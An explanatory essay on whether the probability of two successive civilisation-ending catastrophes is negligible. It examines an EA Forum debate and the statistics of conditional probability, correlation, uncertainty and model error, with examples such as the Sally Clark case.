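# Is a double catastrophe negligible? Independence, repeated collapse and the probability of extinction

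## What is a double catastrophe, and who says it is negligible?

A double catastrophe is a pair of successive disasters, each large enough to end a civilisation. The first brings down the present civilisation. Survivors then rebuild it or, in the extreme case, humans die out and another intelligent species evolves in their place. The second disaster then strikes the successor. People who study the risk of human extinction disagree about whether such a sequence deserves any attention. The argument for ignoring it is that if one disaster of this size is extremely improbable, the probability of two is one tiny number multiplied by another, so nobody needs to plan for it.

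The phrase "double catastrophe" was already used in 2013 for a scenario about geoengineering. Vasco Grilo argued for ignoring double catastrophes in 2024 on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do the most good with limited money and time. He was replying to a user called Arepo, who on 5 April 2024 had published *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, a guide to two calculators. Users enter probabilities for the steps by which a civilisation might advance, collapse or rebuild, and the calculators estimate the chance that humanity's descendants will one day settle other star systems, allowing for any collapses along the way. Arepo thought that longtermists, who give great weight to the far future when they decide what to do now, had never quantified how such collapses affect that chance. David Denkenberger, a co-founder of the disaster-preparedness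 group ALLFED, commented that he had modelled recovery from a single collapse in earlier work on nuclear war, but that he too had seen no analysis of several in a row.

Grilo had read a draft and was less impressed by the project than he had been a year and a half earlier. Leaving aside transformative AI, which would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, he put the yearly probability of human extinction from any of the usual causes below one in a hundred billion. If humans did die out, he thought another intelligent species would very probably evolve in the time the Earth has left.

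Arepo answered that a person can think direct extinction very unlikely and still expect these disasters to greatly damage the long-run future. Survivors might spend millennia exposed to natural hazards. They might also inherit a planet without cheap fuel or ore, and so live with dangerous biotechnology for thousands of years before they had the resources to leave Earth. If a new species evolved, whatever had happened to humans could happen to it too.

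Grilo replied to this last point that the probability of a double catastrophe is "astronomically low to the power of 2" and therefore negligible. He added that a single catastrophe has to be somewhat plausible before further ones matter. He called Arepo's points about exhausted resources great, and said they lacked strength only because he thought the disasters themselves so unlikely. Arepo then asked whether Grilo had written anything on why permanent collapse should be so improbable. Grilo said he had not done so in any depth, but that collapse would take very large losses of both people and infrastructure, and a pandemic, for example, would not directly destroy infrastructure. He had published estimates for extinction, but for permanent collapse he had mainly a line of reasoning.

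### Extinction, collapse and recovery

Some of the disagreement comes from how terms are defined. Human extinction means that no humans remain, but it is less clear whether that is always a catastrophe. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that the replacement of humans by another species need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided the new species shares the intelligence and sentience that make humans matter. She suggests that the best definition of existential catastrophe in terms of extinction is the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. On that definition, the death of the last human is not an existential catastrophe if a suitable successor species appears in time. If that species also died out and had no successor, the catastrophe would be complete.

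A permanent collapse is a worldwide loss of industrial civilisation from which the survivors never recover. Greaves gives the example of a nuclear war or pandemic after which a small population lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced technology. She thinks this would be about as bad as extinction, and the EA Forum's topic page *existential risk* also lists unrecoverable collapse alongside extinction. The term "terminal catastrophe" covers both permanent collapse and extinction.

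In a recoverable collapse the world also loses its industry, but survivors may rebuild it. Nobody alive at the time can tell whether the collapse is recoverable or permanent, because that depends on all of later history. They can only estimate the probabilities. Greaves similarly observes that people living just after a world dictatorship took over could think it very likely to last forever, but could not know that it would.

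Recovery here means regaining roughly today's technology. Grilo used the word in a stronger sense, to mean a return to the present state with roughly the present chances of becoming a benevolent interstellar civilisation. Arepo worried that a successor might regain modern technology with little trouble and then get stuck there. Grilo's definition excludes that case, because a civilisation with worse prospects than today's would not count as recovered.

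A civilisation ultimately needs existential security, a state in which the remaining risk of terminal catastrophe is permanently very low. Arepo treats settling several star systems as roughly equivalent, reasoning that a disaster in one place would spare the others. Before reaching existential security, a civilisation goes through what longtermists call the time of perils, when it has the means to destroy itself but is not yet safe.

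### The argument, with its missing premises

The key step in Grilo's two-sentence reply is the squaring, which relies on the two events being independent. For example, a traveller might set two alarm clocks, each of which fails on one morning in a hundred. One runs on a battery and the other on mains electricity, and nothing that stops one affects the other. When the first fails, the second still has a one in a hundred chance of failing. That figure is a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. The two failures are independent because one happening doesn't change the probability of the other, so both clocks fail together about once in ten thousand mornings.

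If both clocks share a socket and power cuts cause nearly all their failures, each clock is still just as reliable as before. But when the first fails, the second almost certainly fails too, so the traveller oversleeps on nearly one morning in a hundred.

With the missing premises filled in, the argument runs like this:

1. Leaving transformative AI aside, the probability of a terminal catastrophe is astronomically low. (Stated.)
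2. After one such catastrophe recovery is very likely, so it would take a second to lose the future for good. (Stated.)
3. The first catastrophe makes the second neither more nor less likely. (Unstated: independence.)
4. The successor's own risk is as low as ours. (Unstated: equal probability each time.)
5. Both catastrophes are terminal for those they strike, so one estimate serves for both. (Unstated: the same kind of event each time.)
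6. Therefore the probability of a double catastrophe is the square of an astronomically low number, and it is negligible.

If p is the probability of the first catastrophe and q is the probability of the second given the first, then the probability of both is p times q, whatever the two events are. Grilo wrote p times p, so he needs the unstated premises to justify replacing q with p.

Independence and equal probability are easily confused, but either can fail without the other. If the species that replaces humans is more warlike by temperament, its risk of destroying itself is higher than ours, even though the human disaster did not raise it. The probabilities are then unequal but still independent. The assumption about kinds of event fails because an estimate of the chance that everybody dies is of little use for estimating the chance that industry collapses and most people die. The smaller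 disaster takes less destruction, so it should be more probable.

The claim that losing the future takes two extinctions assumes that an heir appears after the first. For a repeat of the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, this time with humans among the dead, Grilo put the chance of no full recovery at about one in two thousand. That is far higher than his probability of extinction, so on his figures the future is much more likely to be lost through one extinction with no heir than through two extinctions. This doesn't undermine his general optimism, because both outcomes are extremely unlikely, but the total risk is greater than the squared probability of extinction.

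### Two things the phrase can mean

In the successor-species reading of a double catastrophe, humans die out, another intelligent species evolves and builds a civilisation, and then that species dies out too. Grilo estimates the gap between the two disasters to be on the order of a hundred million years. In the repeated-collapse reading, humanity survives the first disaster, but industrial civilisation collapses. The survivors' descendants rebuild it over centuries or millennia, and then another disaster causes either a further collapse or human extinction.

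Grilo applied his squaring to the successor-species reading, which was reasonable because he was answering a sentence of Arepo's about a new species. Arepo's models, however, mostly concern repeated collapse. They treat human extinction as a final state, and the transitions of interest are between industrial collapse and recovery. Arepo suggested in an aside that the simpler model could also cover a successor species if its "preindustrial" state were relabelled as one in which humans are extinct and a new intelligent species is evolving, but the published calculators don't do this.

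Grilo's own wording blurs the two. He spoke of the probability of "extinction or permanent collapse" and squared it. A permanent collapse cannot, by definition, come before another collapse of the same civilisation, for there is nothing left to collapse. If the survivors do rebuild, the first collapse was not permanent after all, and its probability was never the one that Grilo squared. Extinction can come first, with a new species to follow, and so can a recoverable collapse. (A permanent collapse could precede a double catastrophe only by a roundabout route, in which the stranded survivors eventually die out and some other species takes over.)

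So the reply applies to repeated collapse only if recoverable collapses are also astronomically improbable. Grilo seems to believe something close to this, as he wrote that catastrophes plausibly leading to extinction or global collapse are very unlikely. But this claim needs its own evidence, because a reader could accept all of his extinction estimates and still reject it.

The two readings also differ in what there is to lose. A rebuilt human civilisation would consist of our descendants, with whatever knowledge and values they had kept from us, while a new species would start from nothing. Arepo thought that if present human values are a lucky accident, a new species is less likely to share them. Grilo saw no reason to expect the values of an equally capable species to be worse than ours. Someone who agrees with Arepo will count much of the loss as occurring when humans go extinct, whatever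 happens to the species that follows.

### What hangs on it

People who care about the far future have to decide whether to work only on preventing extinction or also on preventing disasters that leave survivors. In a thought experiment, the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He held that the difference between the two wars is greater than the difference between peace and the first war. It seems to follow that all effort should go into preventing extinction, a policy Arepo calls "Parfitian fanaticism". Arepo suspects, from anecdotal evidence, that most longtermists hold something like this view.

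Arepo then says what a grantmaker with that policy must believe. For the same money, the chance of averting an extinction must exceed the chance of averting a smaller disaster multiplied by the share of humanity's long-run prospects that the smaller disaster would destroy. Suppose a nuclear war would cut the probability of an interstellar future by 51 per cent, and a funder is twice as likely to prevent such a war as to prevent extinction through a takeover by artificial general intelligence. Twice 51 per cent is more than the 100 per cent that extinction would destroy, so the funder should work on preventing the war, even if a war had very little chance of killing everyone.

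Nearly everything in that sum depends on the 51 per cent, which in turn depends partly on how likely a double catastrophe is. A recoverable collapse damages the far future to the extent that it makes ultimate failure more likely. The share is close to zero if the survivors are nearly certain to recover with prospects as good as today's and a second catastrophe is too improbable to count, but it could be large if a rebuilt civilisation has to go through another time of perils under worse conditions.

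Others have reached Arepo's practical conclusion for different reasons. Liu, Lauta and Maas object to the field's attention to explosive disasters that could kill all humans at once. They think disasters that interact, or that lead to the same end slowly and indirectly, are just as deadly and potentially more likely. *Beyond Existential Risk*, published by the research group Forethought, argues against Nick Bostrom's "Maxipok" principle, under which people who care equally about all times should make reducing existential risk their only priority. It argues that this would be right if likely futures were either extremely good or comparatively worthless, but that there is no adequate reason to think they are. Arepo's argument doesn't depend on rejecting that all-or-nothing view. The calculators adopt it for simplicity, assigning one enormous value to reaching the stars and next to nothing otherwise,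 and lesser catastrophes can still be serious because they change the odds of reaching the stars.

Grilo is not a Parfitian fanatic either. He thought extinction without transformative AI was so unlikely that work to prevent it did not look especially promising, and that indirect measures such as faster economic growth looked better. He would judge projects against civilisational collapse much like other charitable work, by lives saved per dollar, perhaps giving each life more weight when fewer people are alive. He acknowledged that the calculators could still be useful to people with different views about the risks.

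## How is the probability of two successive catastrophes computed?

Simple counting is enough to derive the rule for multiplying the probabilities of two catastrophes.

Suppose someone could list 10,000 equally likely futures, and a first catastrophe happens in 100 of them, so that p is 1 per cent. Suppose also that a second catastrophe follows in 30 of those 100 futures, so that q is 30 per cent. Both catastrophes happen in 30 futures out of 10,000, which is 0.3 per cent, or 30 per cent of 1 per cent. In symbols:

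P(both) = p × q

The other 9,900 futures don't enter into the count. The probability q already includes every effect of the first catastrophe on the second, along with every danger that would have existed anyway, so the calculation doesn't depend on why the second follows as often as it does. To get the probability of three catastrophes in a row, we also multiply by the probability of the third given the first two.

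Squaring p gives the right answer only when q equals p. In the example, that would require a second catastrophe in only 1 of the 100 futures that had a first. The true probability is q/p times the square. This ratio is 30 in the example, and it can be much larger when p is small. If p is one in a million and q is one in a hundred, the probability of both catastrophes is one in a hundred million. Squaring p gives one in a trillion, which is too low by a factor of ten thousand.

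A catastrophe that strikes a successor civilisation cannot be independent, in the textbook sense, of the one before it. Without the first catastrophe there is no successor, so the probability of the second is zero. Someone in Grilo's position can sensibly mean that a successor, once it exists, runs the same risk as a similar civilisation with no disaster in its past. Even then, q is the probability that survivors rebuild multiplied by the probability that a rebuilt civilisation suffers a catastrophe. If these are 90 per cent and 10 per cent, q is 9 per cent. The 10 per cent of cases where nobody rebuilds belong in a separate calculation, because one catastrophe was enough to lose the future.

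### Squaring in a murder trial

In November 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark, a solicitor, of murdering her two baby sons, who had died a little over a year apart. Roy Meadow, a paediatrician testifying for the prosecution, told the jury that each baby in an affluent family without smokers had a 1 in 8,543 risk of sudden infant death syndrome, or cot death, the unexplained death of an apparently healthy baby. He then squared this figure and said that the chance of two such deaths in one family was about 1 in 73 million.

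In October 2001 the Royal Statistical Society publicly objected to the squaring, which is valid only if cot deaths occur independently within families. Nobody had offered evidence that they do. The society thought there were strong reasons to expect the opposite, since an unknown genetic or environmental factor might put a family's babies at higher risk. The mathematician Ray Hill later estimated that a first cot death multiplies the risk for a sibling by about five to twenty, depending on the data. If the factor is ten, q is about 1 in 854, and the chance of two deaths is about 1 in 7.3 million.

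The society also warned that people might mistake 1 in 73 million for the probability that Clark was innocent. The jury needed to compare the probability of two cot deaths in a family with the probability of a mother murdering two of her babies, since both are rare. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, mainly because a pathologist had failed to disclose test results, though the judges also criticised the statistic.

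Meadow made the mistake that premise 3 of the argument about double catastrophes can lead to. He had a figure for one death but no separate figure for a second death after a first. Statisticians could correct him because cot deaths are common enough for them to count the families with two. Nobody has such records for civilisations. A tenfold increase in q, however, would only raise the probability of a double catastrophe from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion, which most people would still ignore. To overturn Grilo's conclusion, q would have to exceed p by many orders of magnitude.

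### The limits on a joint probability

The separate probabilities of two events don't determine how likely they are to happen together, but they do set limits. Suppose two disasters could strike the same world in the same century, each with probability p. They can't both happen more often than either one does, so the joint probability is at most p. It can be as low as zero, unless the disasters are so likely that they must sometimes coincide. If each has a 60 per cent chance, for example, the two chances add up to 120 per cent, so both disasters must happen at least 20 per cent of the time. The joint probability therefore lies between max(0, 2p − 1) and p. Statisticians call these limits the Fréchet bounds.

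If each disaster has a probability p of one in a million, the lower limit for the joint probability is zero. The joint probability is one in a trillion if the disasters are independent, and one in a million if they are fully dependent, meaning that neither ever happens without the other. These last two values differ by a factor of a million, even though p is the same in both cases.

A correlation coefficient, ρ, describes the cases in between. It is 0 when the events are independent and 1 when they always occur together. For two events with the same probability p,

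P(both) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Dividing by p gives q = p + ρ(1 − p), so when p is tiny, q is almost exactly p plus the correlation ρ. A correlation of 0.01 would look like noise in most datasets, but if p is one in a million, it makes q about 1 per cent and the joint probability about one in a hundred million. Even a correlation of one in a million makes the joint probability twice p². Anyone who squares a very small p to get the joint probability is therefore claiming to know that the correlation is zero to about as many decimal places as p has.

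The upper limit also applies to successive catastrophes, because q is at most 1 and so p × q is at most p. If Grilo is right that the first catastrophe has an astronomically low probability, the double catastrophe does too, even if the first made the second certain. Squaring p therefore adds very little to his argument. It matters much more to someone who puts the first catastrophe at 1 per cent, because the square is then one in ten thousand while the upper limit is one in a hundred.

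### "Either" and "both"

Researchers who add up the risks to humanity are usually asking for the chance that at least one disaster happens, and dependence affects that figure quite differently. The chance of at least one of two events is the sum of their probabilities minus the chance of both, because simple addition counts the futures with both events twice. For two risks of 10 per cent each:

| How the two risks are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of both |
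|---|---|---|
| They never occur together | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 19% | 1% |
| They always occur together | 10% | 10% |

If two disasters tend to coincide, the chance that both happen is higher than it would be if they were independent, and so is the chance that neither does. If each has probability p, the chance of at least one is always between p and 2p, so an estimate that assumes independence is wrong by less than a factor of two. The chance of both can be anywhere from zero to p. When p is one in a million, that upper limit is a million times the figure for independent disasters, so the same assumption can make an estimate of a double catastrophe worthless.

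The philosopher Toby Ord deals mostly with total risk in *The Precipice* (2020). Chapter 6 discusses how separate risks combine. According to *A Critique of The Precipice*, which four readers of the chapter wrote as an exercise, Ord suggests that correlation changes how much each risk contributes to the total. When correlation is high, the most probable risks contribute a disproportionately large share.

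Suppose one disaster has a 10 per cent chance of happening and another has a 1 per cent chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 10.9 per cent. Removing the less likely risk lowers this total by 0.9 percentage points, and removing the more likely one lowers it by 9.9. Now suppose the less likely disaster happens only in futures where the more likely one also happens. The total is then 10 per cent. Removing the less likely risk doesn't change the total, because the other disaster would still happen in all of those futures. Removing the more likely risk lowers it by 9 points.

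The critics call Ord's mathematics here very solid, though they find fault with other parts of the chapter. Another essay, *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, criticizes the field for typically treating the risks as nearly independent, and cites *The Precipice* as an example because it estimates each risk separately. This criticism is a little unfair to Ord, who did consider correlation, and it affects his totals less than it might seem to, as the table shows. It would be a serious objection to multiplying two of the separate estimates to get the probability of both catastrophes.

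Adding risks into a total also requires assuming that they differ in probability and not in severity, as *Total existential risk*, a topic page on the EA Forum, explains. That is reasonable for terminal catastrophes, since extinction and permanent collapse are both incalculably worse than a future in which humanity reaches its full potential. The long-run harm of a recoverable collapse depends on what follows, so the multiplication rule has to be applied before that risk can be added to the others.

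### Expected losses

Expected losses are easier to calculate than the probability of both disasters, because they add up whether or not the disasters are independent. Suppose two disasters each have a 10 per cent chance of happening and each would kill a million people. The expected number of deaths is 100,000 from each and 200,000 in all. If the disasters are independent, there is a 1 per cent chance of two million deaths. If they always happen together, that chance is 10 per cent, but the expected number is still 200,000.

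Correlation affects how likely losses are to occur together, which people often care about for its own sake. In 1980 Ralph Keeney gave the first formal definitions of two aims people may have for a policy on risk, spreading danger fairly and avoiding many deaths at once, and proved that they always conflict. If one worker has a 20 per cent risk of death and a colleague has none, they can't both die. Giving each a 10 per cent risk is fairer and leaves the expected number of deaths at 0.2, but creates a 1 per cent chance that both die. Keeney assumed that people's risks were independent. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, thought this limited the relevance of his result to real catastrophes. They extended it to dependent risks and derived the conditions under which more correlation between two people's risks makes the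 situation more catastrophic. For instance, if any accident that kills one worker also kills the other, the chance that both die rises to 10 per cent.

In the example, expected deaths are the same whether or not the disasters are independent, because each disaster kills its million people whatever the other one does. The expected loss to the long-run future does depend on independence if humanity would recover from either disaster alone but not from both. The future is then lost only if both happen, so the expected loss is the value of the future multiplied by the probability of both. With the same two 10 per cent risks, that is 1 per cent of the future's value if the disasters are independent and 10 per cent if they always occur together.

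### Exposure time

A probability of catastrophe means little without a period of time attached, and the two catastrophes in a pair may have very different periods in which to happen. Let λ be a constant yearly rate of catastrophe, with no year's events affecting any other year's. Over T years the chance of no catastrophe is e^(−λT), and the chance of exactly one is λT × e^(−λT). Subtracting both from 1 leaves the chance of at least two:

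P(at least two) = 1 − e^(−λT)(1 + λT)

When λT is small, this is very close to (λT)²/2. Splitting a 200-year period into two centuries shows where the half comes from. If x is λ times 100 years, the chance of one catastrophe in each century is about x². The chance of two in the same century is about x²/2, and this could happen in either century, which adds another x². The total is 2x², which matches the formula's result for the full 200 years, (2x)²/2. Squaring λT therefore gives the chance of one catastrophe in each of two periods of length T, which is twice the chance of two catastrophes in a single such period.

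The illustrative calculation below uses an extinction risk of 5.93 × 10⁻¹² a year, an estimate published by Grilo. It assumes that this rate is exactly right and stays constant, and that a successor is in place immediately.

| When the two catastrophes happen | Probability |
|---|---|
| Both within one century | about 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One in each of two separate centuries | about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| One within a century, another in the following billion years | about 3.5 × 10⁻¹² |
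| At least two at any time in a billion years | about 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The third row is ten million times the second because a billion years is ten million centuries. The yearly danger is the same in both rows, and the catastrophes are independent because none affects any other. But p is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ and q is about 0.6 per cent, because the assumption that the two civilisations are at risk for equally long is false.

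A probability of 3.5 × 10⁻¹² is tiny, and Grilo could fairly say that nobody should plan around it. The last row, about one in 57,000, is harder to call astronomically low. It is so much larger because the first catastrophe may also happen at any time in the billion years. For a decision made now, the third row is more relevant, since people alive today can do more about the next century than about a disaster in the distant future. It is also unrealistic to assume a constant rate over such a long period. A species without industry can't destroy itself with modern weapons, and a civilisation that reached existential security would no longer face the old rate.

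The length of exposure matters more when the yearly danger is higher. At a rate of one in 10,000 a year, also chosen only for illustration, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is about 1 per cent. A successor that took 10,000 years to reach safety would have a 63 per cent chance of suffering one first. The probability of both catastrophes is then about 0.6 per cent, roughly sixty times the square of the risk for one century. Arepo's worry about survivors who spend thousands of years with dangerous technology and few resources concerns both how long they are exposed and how dangerous each year is.

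### Extinction in stages

The multiplication rule applies inside a single disaster as well. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divided the path to extinction into three stages, each with a layer of defence that might stop the disaster. Prevention may keep a catastrophe from starting. If it starts, people may respond before it becomes global. If it does become global, humanity may still be resilient enough for some people to survive and rebuild. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is the product of three numbers:

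- the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe;
- the probability that the catastrophe becomes global, given that it has started;
- the probability that humans die out, given that the catastrophe has become global.

With illustrative values of 10 per cent, 10 per cent and 1 per cent, the product is one in ten thousand. Halving any of the three probabilities halves the product, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise funders to ask which one they could halve the most times with their money. For a large asteroid, the second probability is close to 1 and hard to reduce, because the damage is worldwide almost from the moment of impact, so money would do more good if spent on deflecting asteroids or securing food supplies.

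The second and third probabilities have to be conditional on the earlier failures. A disaster that has already defeated prevention and response is likely to be worse than average, so using humanity's chance of surviving an ordinary global disaster for the last stage could be too optimistic. Conditional probabilities account for this in principle, but someone still has to estimate them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they did not consider how the layers interact. During a pandemic, for example, traffic restrictions might slow the spread of the disease but also delay research on a treatment that would stop it being fatal.

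Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a similar sequence for disasters that involve AI, from a hazardous process to failed intervention to failed recovery. They argue that each step needs its own argument, because evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. They also note that the institutions that prevent a disaster may be the same ones that would organise recovery. If those institutions are weak, prevention and recovery are both more likely to fail, so multiplying their average failure rates would underestimate the probability that both fail. Blocking one step makes that path less likely, but other paths may lead to the same outcome.

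The staged model also helps compare the probability of a recoverable collapse with that of extinction. The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that some global catastrophes would lead to extinction and others would not. With the illustrative values above, a global catastrophe has a probability of 1 per cent and leaves survivors in 99 cases out of 100. Recoverable collapses are among those 99 cases. Not all of them would destroy industrial civilisation, but even if only a tenth did, such a collapse would be about ten times as likely as extinction.

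The third stage already includes some double catastrophes, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues count a risk as causing extinction even if it does so indirectly, hundreds or thousands of years later. In one of their examples, a conventional war becomes nuclear and destroys civilisation. Some people survive, but humanity never recovers, and eventually everyone is killed by another catastrophe that an advanced civilisation could easily have avoided. They also mention a civilisation that recovers in a less robust form before a later disaster wipes it out. Adding a separate allowance for double catastrophes to an estimate built in this way would count these cases twice, whereas an estimate of how often a disaster kills everyone directly would omit them. They describe how likely a collapse is to end in this way as an open and important question.

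In one further case, two global catastrophes come in quick succession and together cause an extinction that neither would have caused alone. *Compound existential risk*, an EA Forum topic page, defines the term as any existential risk that arises from two or more distinct events, which need not be existential risks themselves. The probability of extinction in this case is the product of the probability of the first disaster, the probability of the second given the first, and the probability of extinction given both. If these are 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 5 per cent, the result is one in 20,000. Multiplying the disasters' separate extinction probabilities would give zero, because neither could cause extinction without the other.

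## What if we are unsure how large the risk is?

Two catastrophes can have no effect on each other and still be dependent for a forecaster who doesn't know how likely they are. Suppose the traveller with the alarm clocks buys two new ones from the same factory batch. In half the factory's batches, the clocks never fail. In the other half, each clock fails on one morning in fifty. The traveller can't tell which kind of batch his clocks came from, so for him each has a one in a hundred chance of failing tomorrow. If one does fail, though, the batch must be a bad one, and the other clock has a one in fifty chance of failing too. The chance that both fail is therefore one in 5,000, twice the one in 10,000 he would get by squaring one in a hundred.

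These clocks don't share a socket. Within either kind of batch their failures are independent, so someone who knew which kind the clocks came from could multiply their probabilities of failure. Statisticians call such events conditionally independent. The first failure doesn't affect the second clock, but it does change what the traveller knows about that clock.

### The mean of the square

Let p be the probability that a civilisation like ours dies out before it reaches existential security. Suppose that if humans die out, another species is certain to build such a civilisation, with the same p, and that our extinction has no effect on its chances. This grants Grilo's unstated premises about independence and equal probability. If we knew p, the probability of two extinctions would be p². Since we don't, we have to average p² over the values p might have, weighting each by how probable we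 think it is.

That mean is larger than the square of the mean of p. The difference is the variance, which measures how widely the possible values are spread:

mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p

Unless we are certain what p is, its variance is above zero, so squaring our best estimate gives too low an answer.

The error can be very large. Suppose a forecaster gives a credence of 10⁻⁹ to p being 0.1 and the rest to p being 0.

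- The mean of p is 10⁻⁹ × 0.1 = 10⁻¹⁰.
- The square of that mean is 10⁻²⁰.
- The mean of p² is 10⁻⁹ × 0.1² = 10⁻¹¹.

The chance of two extinctions is a billion times higher than the squared figure. Bayes' rule, which gives the credence a hypothesis deserves after new evidence, shows why. We multiply the old credence in the hypothesis by the probability it gave to the evidence, then divide by the total probability of the evidence. After a first extinction, the credence in "p is 0.1" is

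(10⁻⁹ × 0.1) / 10⁻¹⁰ = 1

A first extinction could happen only if p is 0.1 rather than 0, so if one happened, a second would have a one in ten chance. The calculation is about what someone should expect today, and today's forecaster can already make this inference without having to survive the first extinction.

The result doesn't depend on the extreme hypothesis of exactly zero risk. If the optimistic hypothesis puts p at 10⁻¹², its credence after a first extinction is about 1 per cent, and q is 9.9 per cent. If it puts p at 10⁻¹⁰, the two hypotheses become equally credible and q is about 5 per cent. In the correlation formula given earlier, ρ is about 0.1 for the forecaster in the original example, even though neither extinction influences the other.

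Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the chance that two similar parts will both fail. Collier and Reistle (2024), in *Accounting for Point Estimate Uncertainty in Space Systems Reliability & Risk Analysis*, work through a milder case from their field at NASA. Two failures share one uncertain probability, which follows a lognormal distribution with a mean of 0.10, a variance of 0.016 and a long tail of high values. Squaring the mean gives a 1 per cent chance of both failures. Adding the variance raises this to 2.6 per cent, and a simulation with 20,000 random draws gave the same result. About a fifth of the 2.6 per cent comes from values above 1, which are impossible for a probability, but the figure would still be more than 2 per cent without them.

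Collier and Reistle add that the excess disappears if each part has its own uncertain probability and those probabilities are unrelated. The same is true of civilisations. Our uncertainty about how deadly an engineered virus can be probably applies to a rebuilt human civilisation as much as to ours, but learning how reckless today's governments are would tell us very little about a government ten thousand years from now.

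The shape of the uncertainty matters too. If a forecaster thinks p is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and two in a million, the mean of p² is only a third larger than the square of the mean of p. With a lognormal distribution whose 5th and 95th percentiles differ by a factor of 10,000, the mean of p² is about 2,500 times the square of the mean. Even then, if the mean of p is 10⁻¹⁰, q is only about one in four million. Since q is a weighted average of the possible values of p, it can't be higher than the highest of them, so a forecaster can get a q of one in ten only by giving some credence to p being one in ten or more.

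### What the 90th percentile leaves out

Arepo said he was highly sceptical of single-number estimates for events about which we have virtually no information. Grilo replied that his upper estimates were low as well. He argued that if the mean of p is 10⁻¹⁰, the 90th percentile can't be higher than 10⁻⁹. Otherwise p would have a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 10⁻⁹, and those cases alone would push the mean above 10⁻¹⁰.

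This is correct, and statisticians know it as an application of Markov's inequality. Grilo later illustrated it with money, saying that if a firm's expected profit is $100, its 90th percentile can't be $1 million. That comparison is less safe, because a firm can also make huge losses that cancel out the large profits in the average. A probability can't be negative, so nothing can cancel out the high values of p. (Arepo also doubted that an arithmetic mean was the right way to combine guesses about unknown probabilities, which is a separate question.)

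But the 90th percentile says very little about the mean of p². In each row below, a forecaster gives some credence to one value of p and the rest to p being zero:

| Credence | Value of p | Mean of p | Mean of p² | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 10% | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹¹ | 0.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

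All five forecasters have the same mean, so they agree on the risk of a single extinction, and all five stay within Grilo's limit on the 90th percentile. For the last three, even the 99.9th percentile is zero. Yet their estimates of a double catastrophe range from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰, a factor of ten billion.

None of these estimates exceeds the mean of p, so Grilo can still call a double catastrophe negligible. But he can't get its probability by squaring unless he says how much credence he gives to being badly wrong.

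### Estimates from faulty models

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained a 27 per cent loss that year in one of the bank's hedge funds by saying the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row." Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, quote a commentator who concluded that either August had been a very special month or Goldman's models were wrong. Under a normal distribution, the bell curve used in many financial models, one such move has a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³⁸. If the days were independent, the probability of two in a row would be about 10⁻²⁷⁵. The bank should have concluded from the first bad day that its model was wrong, and after that a second bad day was not surprising.

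Nassim Taleb makes the same point about an earlier failure in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). After the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management went bust in 1998, at least two of its partners excused themselves by calling the losses a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb compares this to measuring a table with a ruler you have no reason to trust, where you may learn more about the ruler than about the table. Under a normal distribution, such an event has a probability of about 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. Suppose an investor had given only a one-in-a-million credence to a rival model, under which the event also had a probability of one in a million. The product, 10⁻¹², is still more than a hundred billion times larger than the normal distribution's figure. After the loss, the investor should be almost certain that the normal distribution was wrong.

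Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied this reasoning to catastrophes that could kill billions of people. They point out that a report which puts a catastrophe at one in a billion has only estimated the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, the probability we want is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

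where the vertical bar means "given". In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, which makes the total about a thousand times higher than the report's figure.

If the first catastrophe happens in this example, the argument was almost certainly flawed, so the chance of a second is about one in a thousand, provided that the same flaw applies to the successor. The chance of both is then about one in a billion, or 10⁻⁹. Squaring the report's figure gives 10⁻¹⁸, and even squaring the figure corrected for possible flaws gives 10⁻¹², which is too low by a factor of a thousand.

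One in a thousand is not a pessimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model suggesting that journals would retract 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers if all received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious errors also occur in physics. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one form of lithium.

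If the report's estimate is already close to zero and its reasoning is flawed, the true risk can be much higher than the estimate but only slightly lower. Ord and colleagues agree that, for most estimates, it would be a good objection that the flaw could be in either direction.

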